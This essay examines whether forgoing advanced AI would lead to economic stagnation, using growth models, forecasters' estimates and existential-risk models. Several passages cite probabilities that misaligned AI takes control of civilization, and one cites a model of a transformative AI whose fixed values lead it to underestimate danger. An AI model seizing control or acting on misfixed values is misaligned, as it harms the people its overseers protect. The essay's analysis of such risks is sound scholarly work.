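Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else when they go badly or slowly. A common illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a brittle rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Production in the model consists of many tasks, each done by people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even when output in some tasks is unlimited.

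Suppose machines become infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Work automated | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gains very small. But this result relies on the strong assumption that nothing else changes, which keeps displaced office workers from moving into nursing, construction or other work that still needs people. The gain would be larger if they did.

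In the full model, machines improve over time and take over research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and the model's income becomes infinite before 2060. In both cases, if a few tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume, based on introspection, that people get better at those tasks.

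For a stagnating world, the assumption that matters most is a different one: the simulated population grows by 1% a year. Whether growth could do without that depends on a feedback loop in which better machines raise output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to better machines. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number Φ. In their central case, where the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, a Φ below 1 gives a long-run growth rate of

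g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Continuing the historical pattern gives a Φ of 0.95. With n at 1%, output eventually grows by 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. With a constant population, long-run growth is zero. The computer-industry case has a Φ of 2.06, and above 1 growth accelerates even if the population stays the same.

By the paper's approximate formula, Φ passes 1 once machines take over about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7%, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each decade, a method they call "heroic". The two rates are so close, and the historical estimate so rough, that the model can't be used to determine whether the slower kind of AI would end growth's dependence on people.

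Others doubt that weak links will limit growth so much. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this issue. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to consider, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. A model by Davidson and coauthors, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews, allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to verify what AI produces, and that this last 1% of the work could hold back the other 99%.

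The more optimistic models rest on a feedback loop. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that for most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. AI able to replace people in both research and production would restore it, since an economy can use extra output to build more machines. Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible this century.

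Advanced AI, defined by its ability to do intellectual work, does not quite meet that condition. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Automating such tasks would also require capable robots. Advanced AI would presumably speed up their development, and it seems more likely than not that it could end a plateau, but in the models this depends on how completely machines replace people.

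### A freeze at the 2026 level

A society that forgoes advanced AI can still use the AI it has. Even if nobody builds a more capable system after 2026, continued use of existing systems and new uses for them would bring large changes, because adoption is far from complete. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Electrification took about fifty years from Edison's experiments to the transformation of factories and cities. If current AI took as long and eventually doubled output, it would add 1.4 percentage points to annual growth for half a century, which few people living through it would call stagnation.

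Growth theory distinguishes a rise in the level of output, even a doubling, from a lasting rise in the growth rate. In the semi-endogenous model, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If current AI doubles what researchers achieve in this model, growth in technology jumps from 1% to 2% a year, but the faster progress also brings the harder problems sooner. With a β of 3 and a constant number of researchers, growth is back to 1% after about 17 years, by which time technology has risen by 26%. Even with a tenfold boost, growth returns to 1% after 30 years, so the boost has to keep increasing to keep growth up.

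Copies of a frozen system could supply such a boost, since owners can run more of them every year. Stewart cites an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more automated researchers, to population growth. If AI could do all of a researcher's work and β were 3, increasing the number of copies by 3% a year would keep technology growing by 1% a year, however few people were left.

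But a system that could do all of a researcher's work would be advanced AI. Under a freeze, people must still do part of the research, and they become the weak link. The table applies Jones and Tonetti's formula to research, with a σ of 0.3. It generously assumes that AI does its share of the tasks instantly and for free. It also assumes that the population shrinks by 1% a year, that technology starts out growing by 1% a year, and that β is 3 and λ is 1. The table's ceilings are multiples of today's technology.

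| Share of research tasks done by AI | Boost to research if freed researchers leave | Ceiling | Boost if they move to the remaining tasks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.59 | 1 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.71 | 2.7 | 2.09 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 1.86 | 7.2 | 2.83 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.08 | 27 | 4.34 |

Nobody knows which row describes current AI. Epoch's scores don't settle this, because someone still has to finish a task that a model gets 65% of the way through. Even in the last row, technology eventually stops advancing. A higher σ would raise the ceilings, and with a σ of 1 or more the human tasks would no longer limit research. The outcome also depends on the terms of a ban. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would slow the growth in copies by limiting chips and research.

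One historical calculation suggests that a freeze on automation would greatly slow productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity by 2023. The size of the loss is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.1, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarized a February 2026 presentation of an earlier version, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The calculation also assumes a stricter freeze than a ban on advanced AI, since a ban would still let firms automate more tasks with current AI, ordinary software and robots.

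### Other ways out

AI built for a single scientific field is probably the closest substitute for more advanced AI. Jones and Tonetti mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of automating one part of research. A single tool like this gives a one-off gain, limited by how much of a field's work it takes over. A steady supply of them would continue the automation that produced much of past growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines keep taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people will still do about 3.5% of tasks a century from now, so growth from this source could last for generations.

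It is less clear whether society could go that far without advanced AI. The bill by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence by performance across a broad range of tasks, so its permanent ban doesn't cover a protein model. The ban might cover a large collection of narrow tools linked together, which could also do much of what the ban was meant to prevent.

Drawing more people into research would postpone a plateau by decades. Suppose the share of people working as researchers rises by 2% a year until it reaches ten times today's level, while the population shrinks by 1% a year. In the model with a β of 3, the ceiling rises from 1.59 to about 2.6 times today's level of technology, and growth falls below 0.1% a year after about 200 years instead of 120. This calculation assumes that new researchers would be as able as current ones. That would be too optimistic if the most talented people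 already work in research, but many talented children in poor countries never get the chance to become researchers.

Better institutions would make each researcher more productive. Thiel blames bureaucracy for much of the slowdown, though he doesn't estimate how much. If reform doubled every researcher's output, the ceiling would rise to 1.91. Even such a large reform would have a modest long-run effect, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity was falling by 5% a year, and at that rate a doubling would offset about 14 years of decline. Institutions could sustain growth only if they kept improving, and it's hard to see how they could keep doubling researchers' output.

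Higher fertility differs in that it changes the growth rate. A return to 2.1 children per woman would remove the ceiling, although progress would keep slowing. Faster progress would require much larger families. With a β of 3 and generations of 30 years, an average of about 2.8 children per woman would make the population grow by 1% a year and technology by a third of a percent. Technological growth of 1% a year would require about five children per woman. Newborns would not start doing research for 25 years or more. The growth also could not last forever, since a population growing by 1% a year would be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years.

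Genetic enhancement could in principle offset the shrinking number of researchers by making each one more able. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation would have to be 1.4 times as productive in research as the one before to keep total research effort constant. A single round of enhancement would give another one-off gain. Lasting growth would need improvements that accumulate over many generations, and nobody has shown how large the cumulative gain could be.

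The dispute about enhancement is mostly over whether governments would allow it. Alexander thinks enhancement is even easier to ban than AI. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed What We Owe The Future on his blog Foxy Scout, argues that human cloning and genetic enhancement are already feasible or nearly so, and that taboos are the main obstacle. He expects at least some countries to experiment with them if stagnation begins to look likely, because doing so could make a country a world power.

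Lifland's argument requires only one willing country, whereas a lasting ban requires every country to comply. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an AI ban, also see a use for enhancement, so a world that renounces AI need not renounce enhancement too. The argument is weakest on timing, because a government that started an enhancement programme would wait more than twenty years for its first researchers but face the political consequences immediately. If stagnation gives a country strong enough reasons to break the taboo on cloning, it also gives that country reasons to break the ban on AI, since AI could bring benefits much sooner.

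A society could also combine these remedies, and in the model their effects multiply. Ten times as many researchers, made twice as productive by better institutions and twice as productive again by enhancement, would do 40 times as much research. If all of this happened at once while the population shrank by 1% a year, technology would level off at about 4.9 times its present level. If the population also stopped shrinking, technology would keep advancing without limit.

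## Estimates of how likely, how long and how dangerous a plateau would be

Growth models show what could prevent a plateau, but whether anyone would act in time is a matter of judgment, and only a few people have put numbers on theirs. The best-known numbers come from a note to What We Owe The Future, in which MacAskill sorted the paths the world could take before 2100 into four groups and gave each a probability.

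| Path before 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Growth slows and tends towards stagnation | 35% |
| Growth speeds up, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| Growth continues at 2 to 4% a year | 25% |
| A catastrophe kills billions of people | 10% |

MacAskill put the chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) takes control of civilization this century at about 3%. He put the chance that civilization ends from any other cause at 0.1 to 1%, with engineered pathogens, automated weapons and still unknown technologies as the main dangers. He expected to disagree with several of these numbers by the time the book came out in 2022.

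The 35% covers any path on which the world economy grows "somewhat slower" than it has for the past hundred years, not only a plateau. It also refers to total output, whose growth would slow if the population shrank, even if each person's income kept rising as before. In Jones's calibrations, technology takes 49 to 133 years to complete half of its remaining rise. A plateau before 2100 is therefore much less likely than 35%, though a slowdown that leads to one later could well begin this century.

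Lifland, in his review of the book, put the probability of stagnation at 5%. The combined forecast of five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that recruits mainly on track record, was also 5%, with individual answers between 1% and 10%. Lifland was one of the five, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Much of the gap between 35% and 5% comes from a disagreement about AI. Lifland thought it 80% likely that somebody would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, by 2100. He inferred that MacAskill's figure was about 33%, by adding the 30% for faster growth to the 3% for an AI takeover. If stagnation happens only in worlds without such AI, their estimates break down like this:

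| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI by 2100 | 67% | 20% |
| Stagnation in those worlds | 52% | 25% |
| Stagnation overall | 35% | 5% |

MacAskill's estimate would have been about 10% if he had taken Lifland's view of AI and kept his own view of everything else. Lifland's would have been about 17% with MacAskill's view of AI. AI timelines therefore account for more than half of the sevenfold difference between their estimates.

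The rest comes from what each expects of a world without transformative AI. Lifland thinks some countries would turn to genetic enhancement or cloning. He also trusts productivity statistics less. He accepts that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, but finds it plausible that the true rate of progress has risen 5- to 50-fold since then without showing up in the figures. This would require a very large measurement error. If progress ran at 1.7% a year in the early nineteenth century, even a fivefold rise would put it above 8% today, and official statistics would be missing most of it.

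The 52% and 25% are the closest available figures for a world where governments ban advanced AI, but neither man was estimating the effects of a ban, and the figures could be too high or too low for that case. If nobody has built transformative AI by 2100 despite trying, research in general may have turned out harder than expected, which would make stagnation likelier for reasons unrelated to AI. A ban could stop AI while other research is going well. But a ban strict enough to work might also hold back chips, algorithms and the sciences that depend on them. Both estimates also date from 2022, when the AI that a society could keep using under a ban was far weaker than it is now.

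MacAskill has since changed his mind about AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He thought an "intelligence explosion" might follow, in which AI drives at least a century of technological progress in a decade. He said that AI models were already doing well on tests of machine learning research, and that AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, did not share many of these views.

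He now worries more about progress that is too fast. He would slow down an intelligence explosion, and suggested around 10% a year as a good growth rate. If he adopted Lifland's 80% for transformative AI and kept his own 52% for stagnation in worlds without it, his estimate for stagnation this century would drop to about 10%. This would not weaken the stagnation argument, because that argument is about what happens if people refuse to build AI that they could have built. It depends only on the 52%, which shorter AI timelines give no reason to change.

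### How long stagnation would last

MacAskill thinks the expected length of stagnation is large even if most periods of stagnation would be fairly short. He supposes that stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years. Taking a couple of centuries as 200 years, the average is

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

About 85% of that average comes from the one-in-ten chance of a very long plateau. The median is still 200 years.

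Lifland estimates that stagnation would last 600 years on average, with a less than 2% chance of lasting ten thousand years or more. For it to last that long, he argues, the world would have to become culturally uniform and stay so for millennia. He considers this less than 5% likely, particularly without new technology to enforce uniformity. He finds it more plausible that repeated catastrophes would set societies back, in which case he would rather build refuges and prepare for recovery than try to speed up research now.

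There is very little evidence for these numbers, because no modern society has gone through a worldwide plateau and the historical slowdowns ended with help from outside. A plateau caused by an AI ban could end sooner than in MacAskill's illustration, since it would last only as long as every country kept to the ban.

### Adding up the risk

A plateau may be dangerous, and more so the longer it lasts. People can already build nuclear weapons and are learning to engineer pathogens. A society that keeps advancing may also develop better defences, such as faster vaccines and reliable ways to spot new diseases. On a plateau, people would still have the weapons without ever developing these defences, and even a small risk in each century would add up.

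If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of extinction within n centuries is

1 − (1 − r)^n

The table applies this to the two ends of MacAskill's range for risks other than AI takeover. The last column combines the first and third durations, weighted 90% and 10% as in his illustration.

| Risk per century | 200 years | 600 years | 10,000 years | MacAskill's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
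| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 63% | 8.1% |

MacAskill's 3% risk of AI takeover falls within the plateau's range of 1.1% to 8.1%, and a risk of about 0.29% per century would make the plateau equally dangerous. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3% is already discounted for the likelihood that nobody builds transformative AI this century, while the plateau's range assumes that stagnation has already begun. If the chance that somebody builds transformative AI is 33%, the risk of a takeover given that they do is about 9%, slightly above the plateau's range. On MacAskill's numbers, a world without transformative AI has only about an even chance of stagnating this century.

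Lifland put the chance of an AI takeover this century at 35%, and the Samotsvety forecasters put it at 25%. A plateau with an average length of 600 years carries a much lower risk, at most 5.9% even at 1% per century.

The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that risk stays constant. About four fifths of both totals comes from the 10% chance of a ten-thousand-year plateau, during which the calculation assumes that nobody disarms, no treaty reduces the risk and no arsenal decays. If risk started at 1% per century and halved every century, the total would be about 1.5% instead of 8.1%. Risk could fall without new technology, since people could still dismantle warheads and guard laboratories better. It could also rise if declining states lost control of their weapons, or if the population became so small that a lesser disaster could wipe it out.

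Some of this risk would exist without a plateau. A society that keeps growing faces the same weapons until it develops defences against them, and it may invent worse ones. Stagnation adds to the danger only if growth would have made the world safer.

### Models in which growth leads to safety

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity can destroy itself but does not yet have the means to prevent it. If better protection would end the danger, a plateau would leave humanity stuck in the most dangerous period of its history.

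In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect existential risk to fall eventually. In his model, society divides its workers and researchers between consumer goods and safety. Producing more goods raises existential risk, and safety work lowers it. As people grow richer, extra goods add less to their lives, while the lives they stand to lose get better, so they move workers into safety. Risk therefore rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, an announcement of a magazine article based on this work, Aschenbrenner concluded that it is "stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

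Aschenbrenner also warns in an early draft that, under the model, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if a larger economy raises risk strongly and the returns to research diminish rapidly. Rapidly diminishing returns are the first premise of the stagnation argument, so someone who relies on that premise to predict a plateau has less reason to expect that growth would have brought safety.

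Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced this with a simpler model. It starts without policy, and the hazard rate, the risk of existential catastrophe per year, depends only on how advanced technology is. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Surviving forever is therefore possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

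On a permanent plateau, technology never changes, so the hazard rate stays constant. If that rate is above zero, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. Life may have been safer then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

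Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology. If the world is on course to become safe, this lowers cumulative risk, even if the hazard rate rises at first. If it is not, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster progress does not reduce the chance of long-term survival.

Humanity's chance of long-run survival in this model falls to zero only if the plateau never ends. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would have even odds of lasting about 69,000 years. A two-century plateau followed by renewed growth would barely reduce the chance of long-run survival unless the risk per century is much higher than MacAskill believes.

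### How wealth could lower risk

The second part of the paper adds a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. If A is the highest level of consumption that technology allows and x is the share people actually consume, consumption is A × x. The hazard rate is

h = h0 × A^a × x^b

where h0 is a constant, b is greater than a, and b is also greater than 1. Better technology raises the risk if people consume everything it makes possible, which fits the history of nuclear weapons and biotechnology. But because b is greater than a, people can lower the risk by holding their consumption steady and putting all the gains from progress into safety. In practice, this could mean paying for disease detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process.

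The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a γ of 1.5, doubling a person's consumption makes an additional dollar worth about 65% less to them. If γ is above 1, the planner eventually gives up consumption fast enough for the hazard rate to fall exponentially, and humanity has a chance of surviving forever. Catastrophe is eventually certain if γ is 1 or less, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it is above 1. Safety becomes worth the lost consumption even at an ordinary discount rate, so the planner needs no special concern for the distant future.

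They illustrate the model with a simulation in which γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. In the simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving forever, starting from today, is about 65%. Skipping ten years ahead along the path of technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

In the simulation, a 200-year plateau at today's level of technology, followed by growth as before, would multiply the chance of survival by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, reducing it from 65% to 53%. The loss is much larger than in the earlier table because the simulation uses a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century, which is about ten times the top of MacAskill's range. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose this rate to match a figure economists often cite from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy,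 not because of any new evidence about weapons or pathogens.

Slow growth can be fatal in this model too. If technology rises in proportion to time raised to the power k, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if k is greater than

(b + γ − 1) / ((b − a)(γ − 1))

In the simulation, a is 1 and b is 2, so k has to exceed 5. In Jones's growth model, k is only one third, because technology eventually rises with the cube root of time if the number of researchers stays constant and ideas get harder to find at the rate he estimates. With these parameters, a society that escaped the plateau by stopping its population from shrinking would still face eventual catastrophe, because its hazard rate would fall too slowly.

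One case in the paper favours stagnation. If γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain whatever happens, but a society that stops at a low level of technology may have a hazard rate so low that it can expect to last a very long time. Faster growth could quickly raise the hazard rate to a higher permanent level and so shorten humanity's life expectancy.

The results also assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that developing vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more for safety than changing the pace of all research. They also give an example in which faster technological progress is disastrous because safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and cannot keep up. A ban on advanced AI slows one technology much more than others, so a result about the overall pace of progress cannot establish whether the ban raises or lowers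 risk.

### Doubts about the time of perils

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting risk to be high for a few centuries and then very low are weak. People who think risk is high today usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising.

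Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad grants that institutions may become more patient and countries more united, but doubts that this would reduce risk enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a single world government, its leaders would have twenty times as many people to protect, so preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to them. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Others hope that people will settle other planets, which would help against asteroids, but a group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to a Martian colony as well.

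Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several objections to the original version. The model treats consumption as the source of risk, as with climate change, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, although each country has an incentive to leave the protection of humanity to others.

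Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers Thorstad's criticism, and it does make technology a direct source of risk. But it still relies on a planner who acts for everyone. In a criticism quoted in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 post, Carl Shulman says this assumes away nearly all of the problem. A planner who acted for all of humanity would never have built nuclear arsenals, and would have invested enough after the SARS coronavirus outbreak of the early 2000s to stop COVID-19 early. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear one another, and greater wealth does not remove that fear.

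Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an economy run by transformative AI in which rising consumption still increases existential risk. If the AI's values become fixed before anyone recognizes this connection, it may underestimate the danger and fail to take precautions. Wealth would then not lead to spending on safety in the way Aschenbrenner describes.

Thorstad shows how much humanity's chance of survival depends on the length of the dangerous period. He takes a risk of 20% per century as an example of a pessimistic estimate. At that rate, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. A plateau that extends the danger from two centuries to ten would therefore greatly reduce the chance of reaching safety. It would lose this disadvantage if the danger never ended, even with growth. A rate of 20% would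 be too high for a world with a successful AI ban, since misaligned AI accounts for a large part of most pessimistic estimates.

### A plateau also stops new dangers

The hazard rate may depend on what people are inventing, rather than on the technology they already have, as assumed so far. Creating a new virus in a laboratory, or switching on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict, is dangerous at the time, and a society that stops doing such things avoids that danger.

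Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* explores how to weigh the benefits of developing AI against its risks. Under the classification in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's January 2025 slides, it belongs with models in which developing new technology creates the risk. The hazard rate in these models is proportional to the speed of progress, so it is zero when progress stops. Ten risky experiments carry the same combined risk whether people run them in one year or over a hundred, and the only way to lower that risk is to make the experiments safer or leave some out. A permanent plateau therefore carries no further risk in these models, although it makes extinction certain in the model with a constant hazard rate.

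The dilemma is then how much risk to accept for greater wealth, which again depends on γ. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, people today consume about nine times as much as they would need for life to be just worth living. Suppose that, from this starting point, a single gamble on AI either multiplies consumption by ten or kills everyone. The gamble is worth taking if the risk of extinction is below 26% with a γ of 1.5, or below 51% with a γ of 1. If γ is 1.5, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of no more than 33%, because extra consumption can then do only a limited amount of good.

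These limits assume that refusing the gamble is safe. If refusing led to a plateau with its own 8.1% risk of extinction, the limit for a tenfold rise in consumption would increase from 26% to 32%. On these numbers, a dangerous plateau strengthens the case for AI somewhat, but how much people value extra consumption matters more.

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, further progress can lower the risk by producing technical solutions or by making society rich enough to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

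The danger of a plateau therefore depends on how much of today's risk comes from things that already exist, a point the commenter riceissa raised in response to Aschenbrenner's post. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates put human-caused existential risk over the next hundred years at about 19%. Riceissa removed misaligned AI and unforeseen dangers from that total and reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, which left a risk of 0.3 to 4% per century for a world in which growth had stopped.

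Trammell replied that most of Ord's 19% comes from technologies he expects later in the century. He guessed that the present risk might be 1% per century, mostly from existing nuclear weapons and an already unstable climate, and that stopping growth would lower it only to about 0.8%. The two disagreed about how much a halt would help, but Trammell's estimate for a halted world lies within riceissa's range. Over MacAskill's mixture of short and long plateaus, the total risk would be 3.1% if the risk per century were 0.3%, 7% if it were 0.8%, and 17% if it were 4%.

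A commenter quoted in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* points out that stagnation might be safer than continuing to advance if risk is low today and has yet to peak. Suppose reaching safety means passing through two centuries that each carry a 10% risk. The total risk is 19%, and a plateau with a 0.1% risk per century would take about 21,000 years to reach the same total.

But the stagnation argument places the plateau above today's level of technology. In Jones's model, technology rises by another 50 to 150% before it levels off. By then biologists could have made it much easier to engineer a pathogen, and there might be too few researchers to develop a defence. Riceissa thought a halt now would be fairly safe, but would worry more about one just after the invention of something dangerous.

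## Philosophical arguments about how bad a plateau would be

A plateau could be a disaster even if nobody dies of it. Philosophers disagree about how bad it would be partly because some compare it with extinction, which makes a comfortable plateau look good, while others compare it with the best future humanity might have had, which can make it look almost worthless.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

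In 2013, Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He counted permanent stagnation as the second kind. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, quotes his description of one form, "plateauing", in which progress flattens out perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below technological maturity. He considers a civilization technologically mature when it has nearly all the abilities that any civilization could acquire.

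That description fits the plateaus in Jones's growth model. People there could be happy, and healthier, freer and richer than people are today, and the description would still apply because of everything they never went on to do.

It is less clear whether a comfortable plateau fits Ord's account. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, and describes the last as a civilization locked into "a terrible form, with little or no value". Few people would call a comfortable plateau terrible. But in another passage, quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord writes that merely locking in the current state would count as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it. His example is irrevocably giving up further technological progress. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child.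 The child doesn't suffer at the time, but may lose most of what its life could have been.

The two passages agree only if "little value" means little compared with what was possible. Ord also requires that very little of humanity's potential remains, so a plateau that people could later leave would not meet this condition.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) considers the two definitions essentially equivalent and tries to make them more exact. She suggests that an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, perhaps 90% or 50%. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would still qualify. A treaty against advanced AI that lowered the chance of a great future from 60% to 40% would destroy a third of the expected value, which is a heavy loss but below both thresholds.

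Greaves also points out that never settling space is not an event in the ordinary sense. Failing to settle it might not be a catastrophe, even if settling it would be a huge gain, but a decision that made settlement much less likely could be one. A treaty that banned AI forever might therefore count as a catastrophe while a slow drift into the same plateau did not. People would live the same lives in either case, which is a good reason not to give the label much weight.

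### Level and loss

Longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, have an argument for treating stagnation as seriously as extinction. Suppose people never build advanced AI and therefore never settle other star systems. They live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until an asteroid or a supervolcano kills them. If that future achieves only a billionth of what humanity could have achieved, longtermists argue, stagnation loses nearly as much as extinction would.

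Ten billion people living for 100,000 years adds up to 10^15 years of life. At 80 years each, that makes 12.5 trillion lives, roughly a hundred times as many as there have been so far. If this is a billionth of the best possible future, that future contains 1.25 × 10^22 lives. The table compares several outcomes, treating all lives as equally good.

| Outcome | Future life, in 80-year lives | Share of the best future lost |
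|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 0 | 100% |
| Plateau, population shrinking by 1% a year | 12.5 billion | 99.9999999999% |
| Plateau, population steady at 10 billion | 12.5 trillion | 99.9999999% |
| Spacefaring future, a tenth as good as the best | 1.25 × 10^21 | 90% |

The middle column shows each outcome's level, which is the value it contains. The last column shows its loss, which is how far that value falls short of the best that was possible. Extinction and both plateaus have almost the same loss, but the level of the steady plateau is 12.5 trillion lives higher than that of extinction.

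Given its assumptions, the longtermist argument is right about the size of the loss. But it does not show that a plateau would be nearly as bad as extinction in any sense that the people living through it would recognize. Suppose two families, each with $10,000 in savings, miss out on a $10 trillion jackpot, and one of them also has its savings stolen. Measured against the jackpot, their losses are almost the same, but the family that was robbed has also lost the money it already had.

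Large losses are also common. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. He thinks even a world free of today's most glaring flaws and full of the things people now want could fall radically short. If so, a society that builds advanced AI successfully and lives wonderfully with it would probably still lose more than 90% of the possible value. Anyone who calls a plateau a catastrophe because of how much value it loses has to explain why that future isn't one too. Pointing out that a tenth of the best future is still a hundred million times as much value as the steady plateau contains doesn't explain this, because it compares how much value the two futures contain rather than how much they lose.

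The steady plateau also fits poorly with Jones's growth model, in which technology reaches a ceiling only if the population keeps shrinking. If a population of ten billion shrank by 1% a year, it would have about 12.5 billion lives' worth of future left, a thousandth of the longtermist's figure. With a steady population, a β of 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, technology would keep improving, reaching about 14 times its present level after 100,000 years. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to reach other stars.

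### What people alive today would lose

The longtermist argument counts people who may never be born. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist regardless of the choice being made. Bostrom asked in 2026 what such a view implies about superintelligence.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy as long as

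(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds if x is below about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life in each case.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence extended remaining life from 40 years to only 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would be 33%. If people discounted future years by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom calls medium, it would be 44% even with the full 1,400 years.

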